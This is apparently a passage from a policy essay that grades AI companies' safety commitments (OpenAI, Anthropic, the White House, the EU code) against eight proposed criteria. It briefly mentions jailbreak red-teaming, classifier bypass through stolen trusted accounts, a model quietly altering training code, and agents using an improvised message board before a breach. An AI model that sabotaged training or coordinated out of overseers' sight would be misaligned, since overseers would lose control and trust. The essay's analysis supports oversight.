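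### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed common safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and have safeguards ready before each increase in capability.

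*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, quotes its two principles. One calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. The other would require developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they go beyond each capability threshold. Neither principle gives a level for a limit or threshold, defines "sufficient", or mentions a particular harm.

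According to Downes, OpenAI cites perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress. Developers could calculate it on the same hidden texts, so a limit on perplexity would be exact and hard to reinterpret, but someone would still have to choose the number. Perplexity is also only distantly related to harm, because two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in hacking ability after further training.

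Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for the first principle, since a limit that can evolve without any rule for how it evolves could eventually permit anything. It is a little harsh for the second, which would at least rule out crossing an agreed threshold without demonstrating anything. OpenAI also has a reasonable excuse for leaving the numbers open, because it describes the proposal as a starting point and other companies would have to agree to the numbers. That excuse will no longer apply once negotiations begin. If the companies then adopt the principles without setting the numbers, each of them could sign without changing what it does.

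### Fixing the breach and leaving the method open

Most arguments for flexibility are about how a company reduces a risk, while the untestability argument is about how anyone would know if the company failed. For many harms, a company can satisfy both sides by defining failure precisely and leaving its methods open. In the ransomware case, a fully vague commitment might read, "If a model gives significant help to criminals, we will apply appropriate safeguards in line with industry practice." The company could instead promise, "We will not release a model if outside testers with the skills and patience of a ransomware gang get working malicious code from it in more than 37.5% of attempts."

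The second version names the attacker, and a test result could show that the company had broken it. It doesn't mention filters, so the company could use them, check its customers' identities, train the model to refuse, or develop a better method later. If the figure turned out to be wrong, the company could change it for the next model and explain why.

Anthropic's promise to keep its weapons classifiers at least as robust as the first set fixes a minimum and leaves the method open.

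Testability and flexibility still conflict for harms such as hidden sabotage, where nobody yet knows which observation would reveal a breach. A made-up number would be worse than none there, because staff would work towards it and readers would trust it. Anthropic can still say in advance what evidence would change its mind. For protections against misuse, Version 2.2 of its policy required it to specify in advance the evidence that would show a system was operating within the accepted range of risk, though Anthropic could choose that evidence itself. Version 3.4 has no such requirement, although none of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy counts against keeping one.

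## How should the adequacy of a commitment be judged?

Two existing proposals are useful starting points for judging a commitment. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to grade a company's whole framework, and Wang and colleagues ended their study of the White House commitments with advice on writing better ones. But a company could do well by either standard without connecting its safeguards to any harm.

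### Two existing proposals

Alaga and colleagues proposed seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators when only four companies had published a framework. The table groups the criteria by the question they help to answer.

| Question | Criteria | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness | Causal pathways, evidence, expert agreement; safety margins, backup measures, stress tests, revisions |
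| Would the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Difficulty, competence, resources; ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight; staff with enough time and independence |
| Could outsiders confirm both? | Transparency, external scrutiny | Clear, complete and reasoned text; expert reviews and audits |

Graders rate the framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. Experts can grade frameworks through a survey, a Delphi study (where they grade, discuss their reasons and grade again), or an audit with access to confidential information.

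The rubric's main strength is its breadth. For example, it covers whether the product team can interfere with the staff who carry out the framework, which nobody could learn from the list of safeguards. It also sets a demanding test of completeness, which is that a third party should be able to implement the framework without the company's help. Anthropic's phrase "noteworthy security controls" fails this test because nobody could implement the controls from that description.

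For the indicator closest to traceability, graders judge whether clear causal pathways explain how the framework would keep risk acceptable. But they judge the framework as a whole, so one with a convincing overall explanation could score well even if one of its safeguards interrupts no path to harm. The indicator is also only one of three for credibility, and Alaga and colleagues expect graders to grade criteria rather than individual indicators, because grading all 21 indicators would often take too long. They acknowledge that abstract criteria may lead to inconsistent grades. Stelling and colleagues, who wrote their 65 criteria partly in response, object that a word like "robustness" leaves open which practices would satisfy it.

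Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. A commitment should be precise, stating its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. It should target particular companies or roles in the supply chain. The White House did this in 2024 when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to combat image-based sexual abuse. The public should be able to verify the commitment, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

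Their advice about evidence responds to a problem, since companies and assessors can disagree about whether a commitment has been met. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards the 2023 commitments, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because Salesforce hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. The commitments were so vague that both companies may have been sincere.

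However, a promise can follow all three recommendations without naming a harm. For example, a government could ask makers of image generators to watermark every image and offer a public detection tool. Without a stated harm, readers couldn't tell whether a watermark that criminals can crop out is good enough.

### Eight criteria for a single clause

The eight criteria below are a new proposal, based mostly on existing work. The threshold and the effectiveness target come from Campos and colleagues' paired risk and control indicators. The breach condition extends Wang and colleagues' advice about evidence, and several other criteria adapt duties in the EU code. The criteria apply to one clause at a time, because a framework can be exact about one danger and vague about another.

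| Criterion | Passes | Partly passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm and severity | Names the damage and gives a figure or a past event to compare it with | Names the damage, with no severity or only an adjective such as "catastrophic" | Names no damage |
| 2. Actor and route | Identifies who or what causes the harm, with their skill or resources, and the steps from the model to the harm | Gives only one of these, or a route that stops short of the harm | Gives neither |
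| 3. Threshold | Anyone with the evidence could tell whether a model had reached it | Describes a real condition, but someone must interpret a word such as "significantly" | Has none, or relies only on the company's opinion |
| 4. Tie to the route | Gives the step that each safeguard interrupts, and the step leads to a named harm | Does this for only some safeguards, or the step leads to no named harm | Links no safeguard to a step |
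| 5. Effectiveness | Sets a target and a test for each safeguard, or for the whole set together | Some safeguards have a target or a test, but not all have both | Has neither |
| 6. Remaining risk | States how much risk is left and what that estimate assumes | States one of these | States neither |
| 7. Breach | States a finding that would break the promise, and what the company must then do with the model | Readers can work out such a finding, but not what happens to the model | Only complete inaction would break it |
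| 8. Changes | Has or requires a dated log with reasons, open to the public or an outside checker | Has or requires a log without reasons | Has no log |

Three rules should help two readers reach the same grade. First, the readers should read the clause together with any definitions and general rules that apply to it. Second, if the text only requires the company to supply something later in a specified document, the clause partly passes on that criterion. The log of changes is an exception because it can only grow over time. Third, the readers should quote the words that earn each grade so that they can quickly find the source of any disagreement.

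Under the fifth criterion, a target can be a number, a fixed point of comparison, or a described attacker who must fail. The target has to be fixed because a company that promises to match its usual practice can lower the target by weakening that practice.

Once a company has set a risk tolerance, the threshold and the target depend on each other. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice the safeguard is often fixed and developers can vary only the model's ability. A clause can then start by describing the safeguard and state when it stops being enough.

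In the invented ransomware case, gangs make 200 attempts a year at $4 million per success, and the filter stops 80% of them from getting the model's help. If an attempt with help succeeds with probability *p* and one without it succeeds 2% of the time, the expected yearly loss is:

200 × $4 million × (0.2 × *p* + 0.8 × 0.02) = $160 million × *p* + $12.8 million

This reaches the $25 million tolerance when *p* is about 7.6%. The company could therefore promise not to release a model with this filter if the model would raise the gangs' chance of success above 7.6%. The promise would have an observable threshold even though the company could not improve the filter.

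### Checking in both directions

The eight criteria can miss gaps between clauses, so a reader should also check the whole document for harms that have no safeguard and safeguards that aren't tied to any harm. The simplest method is a grid with a row for each route to harm and a column for each safeguard. The reader marks a cell only where the text explains how the safeguard blocks that route. This example grid is for an invented framework.

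| Route to harm | Filter on answers | Customer identity checks | Encrypted weights | Image watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang gets malicious code from the product | Yes | Yes | | |
| A gang runs a stolen copy | | | Yes | |
| The model attacks a hospital without instructions | | | | |

The third row is empty, so the framework lists a harm but no measure to prevent it. The watermark's column is also empty. The watermark may still be worthwhile, but the company should either name the harm it addresses or stop counting it as protection against these attacks.

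An empty column can matter as well as an empty row, because staff may be spending time on a measure that reassures readers without reducing any of the listed dangers. The grid shows only whether a measure is linked to a danger, so readers still need the fifth criterion to find out whether anyone has to test that link.

### Three clauses scored

The first clause is the opening row of Anthropic's table, on known chemical and biological weapons. The second is the White House commitment on protecting model weights. The third is Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's code, which requires each signatory to define a Security Goal naming the attackers its security must stop. The grades for the third also reflect the code's glossary and the security measures that serve the goal.

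| Criterion | Anthropic: known weapons | White House: model weights | EU code: Security Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm and severity | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| 2. Actor and route | Passes | Partly | Partly |
| 3. Threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 4. Tie to the route | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 5. Effectiveness | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| 6. Remaining risk | Partly | Fails | Partly |
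| 7. Breach | Partly | Partly | Passes |
| 8. Changes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Some of these grades were easy to assign. Anthropic describes people with basic technical training who make or obtain a weapon and then use it, which meets the second criterion. The White House text refers to "unsanctioned release", but release is a step towards harm and does not itself injure anyone, so the commitment fails the first criterion.

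#### The close calls

Anthropic's clause on known weapons refers to "catastrophic damages" without giving a figure. The next row, on novel weapons, uses COVID-19 as a comparison, so it would pass. Anthropic could raise the grade for known weapons by adding a sentence with a similar comparison.

Anthropic still needs a threshold for these weapons, even though its protections are already running, because it has to decide whether each new model, perhaps a small or specialised one, can "significantly help" such people. That decision requires interpretation, so the clause partly passes.

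Effectiveness was the hardest grade to decide for Anthropic. Its classifiers must stay at least as robust as its first set, and it uses red-teaming and bug bounties to look for jailbreaks. The classifiers alone would pass, but the clause also covers unnamed security controls that have no target or test, so it gets a partial pass.

The jailbreak-finding goal that Anthropic met in October doesn't change this, because a company could find many flaws in a weak filter. The goal also didn't cover theft.

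The White House commitment also seems to set a target, but it defines that target by comparison with the company's own trade secrets, and this standard isn't fixed. The text also includes no test, so the commitment fails the fifth criterion.

The EU code requires security measures that stop the outside team described in the glossary. Signatories must also use red-teaming to assure themselves that their measures meet this goal. The code therefore sets a target and a test, but it doesn't specify how many such teams must fail before the company can be confident.

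The EU code and the White House commitment only partly meet the requirement to link safeguards to the harm they are meant to mitigate. Their safeguards address insiders, theft or leaks, but neither document explains how these would lead to harm.

The EU threshold leaves room for dispute. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can calculate that number, but it can contest the presumption. The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But a model could be worse at most tasks and better at hacking, and the code doesn't explain how to compare such a model with the downloadable one.

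When a company breaches a commitment, the relevant difference is what happens to the model. Readers can tell that Anthropic would break its promise if its classifiers became easier to bypass than the first set. Once staff report the problem, Anthropic's policy requires an investigation and corrective action. If the report is substantiated and the safety risk is material, the company must notify its board and may tell the public. The clause doesn't require it to restrict or withdraw the model. A clause on the same danger might have passed if it had come with the commitment to pause that Williams and Freund describe in the policy's first version.

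The EU code passes more narrowly than the table suggests. A signatory's security measures would not meet the code's goal if a team like the one the code describes could take the model's weights. If the resulting risk is unacceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The phrase "as necessary" leaves room for argument, but the range of required actions is clear.

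The code requires signatories to keep a log explaining how and why they updated their frameworks. The log goes to the AI Office, and the public might see only a summary, but under the criterion, an outside body can do the checking. The White House text sets up no way to record changes, although it states that companies intend the commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. When officials changed the scope for the second group of companies, readers had to compare the two texts themselves to see what was different.

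#### Gaps that the grades hide

Checking in both directions reveals problems that the table doesn't. For example, Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass its classifiers, so someone who stole such a user's account might get help that the classifiers would otherwise block. The row lists access controls for these users but doesn't show whether they would prevent this misuse.

The EU code defines insider threats to include AI models as well as people. One of its security objectives is to reduce the risk that a model sabotages the training or use of models, but the only measure the European Commission's text lists for this objective is checking training data for signs of tampering. That check would miss a model that quietly changes the training code but not the data. Signatories can add their own measures, but one that followed only the list would not guard against this kind of sabotage.

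#### Why there is no total score

Adding up the grades would hide a fatal weakness. Alaga and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own rubric and suggest multiplying scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. Suppose one framework scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while another scores 0.5 on all three. The first has a higher average than the second (0.63 against 0.5) but a lower product (0.081 against 0.125).

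However, the weights in their suggested formula don't affect the ranking. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every framework's product, so the order stays the same. Graders who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to raise its score to a power, for example by squaring it.

It is simpler to treat the first and fourth criteria as necessary for traceability. A clause that names no harm, or links no safeguard to a step, is then not traceable, however well it meets the other criteria. By this rule, the White House commitment is not traceable, and the other two clauses are partly traceable.

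Nobody has tested whether different readers would agree on these grades. Independent readers should score the same clauses separately and publish how often they agree, as Wang and colleagues did. They would also need to allow for agreement by chance. Fifteen of the 24 grades in the table are "partly", five are passes and four are failures. Two readers who assigned grades at random in those proportions would agree about 46% of the time, so agreement on half the grades would be little better than chance.

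### Four objections

#### A precise threat model can be wrong

A clause could meet all eight criteria and still protect against the wrong attacker. For example, the EU code describes an outside attacker roughly comparable to ten experienced people, but it doesn't explain how to count the AI agents such a team might use. Capable agents could let ten people do the work of a much larger group, so a company that tested its security against ten people with ordinary tools might pass its own test and still have its model stolen.

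This objection is correct, and it limits what a good set of grades can show. But it isn't a reason to prefer vague commitments, because critics can point out what the code's number omits, and the AI Office can ask signatories to test against a team with agents.

Companies can also look for errors in the threat model itself. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued separately that its threat modelling was sufficient, and listed as one limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Alaga and colleagues suggest going further by having independent experts attack the framework, challenge its main assumptions and check it against a list of worst cases. Red-teaming a model is less likely to find these errors because it usually starts from the company's own idea of what to look for.

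#### Some details should stay secret

A company should be able to get a good grade without publishing the exact steps its filter detects. An auditor who has seen the full text can apply the same criteria, then publish the grades without the details. Readers would see two grades for each criterion, one for the public text and one for the complete version. A security section might pass partly on the public text and fully on the complete version. Readers would then know that the company has tied its controls to particular routes, without learning what the controls or routes are.

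Anthropic's rules for full external review already require a similar judgment. The reviewer must comment on whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance, and whether any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report. Adding eight grades would take little extra work, since the reviewer already has to read the evidence.

The reliability of the private grade depends on the auditor's independence and access. If the company chose which documents the auditor saw, a pass would mean much less. The auditor should therefore list the categories of evidence it received and what the company refused to provide. The public text should also name the harm in every case, because the public can't judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what it is.

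#### Small developers have less money

Several of the criteria require mostly writing. A small company can cheaply name a harm, an actor and a route, explain which safeguard interrupts which step, and keep a log. It is more expensive to test the model against the threshold, test the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. Skilled testers may need weeks for each model, which is a much greater burden for a company with 20 employees than for one with thousands.

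The European Commission's code deals with this partly by making compliance easier for small companies. They may put less detail in their reports on each model, and the AI Office may help them arrange outside testing. Companies can also do less for a model no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. Anthropic likewise recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding who must provide a safety analysis.

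Relief should depend mainly on how dangerous the model is, because a small company's model could do as much harm as a large company's, for example by helping someone build a weapon. If a small company's model is weaker in every relevant respect than one anyone can download, a short explanation of that comparison may be enough. A small company with a dangerous model could still save money by sharing threat models and tests with other developers, which the code encourages.

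The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face its obligations. But they warned that the computing threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. If the EU doesn't raise the threshold, many companies could have to write detailed scenarios for models that add little danger.

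#### Unknown harms need a search

All eight criteria apply to harms that a document already names. A company could therefore list one danger, tie its safeguards to it perfectly, and score higher than a competitor that honestly listed ten and had safeguards for only six. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies do badly on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, with scores near zero.

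A longer list of harms would help with known dangers but not with a new one, so a document also needs to commit the company to searching for new harms. Readers can grade this commitment separately from the document's individual clauses. The document passes if it states who or what process looks for new harms, when the search takes place, and what happens to the findings. It partly passes if it only promises to look, or if it explains how the company chose its current list, and otherwise it fails.

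The EU code would pass because, before putting a model on the market, a signatory must compile a list of possible risks, consult sources such as past incidents, and run open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. It must then put any systemic risk it finds through the rest of the code's assessment. The code also requires signatories to consider near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Anthropic's policy would partly pass, because its risk reports must explain how the company decides which catastrophic risks to assess.

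Near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a route to harm before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using an improvised message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A duty to search for such routes would have required the company to ask what harm those agents could cause if they continued, add that route to its list, and decide which safeguard would interrupt it.
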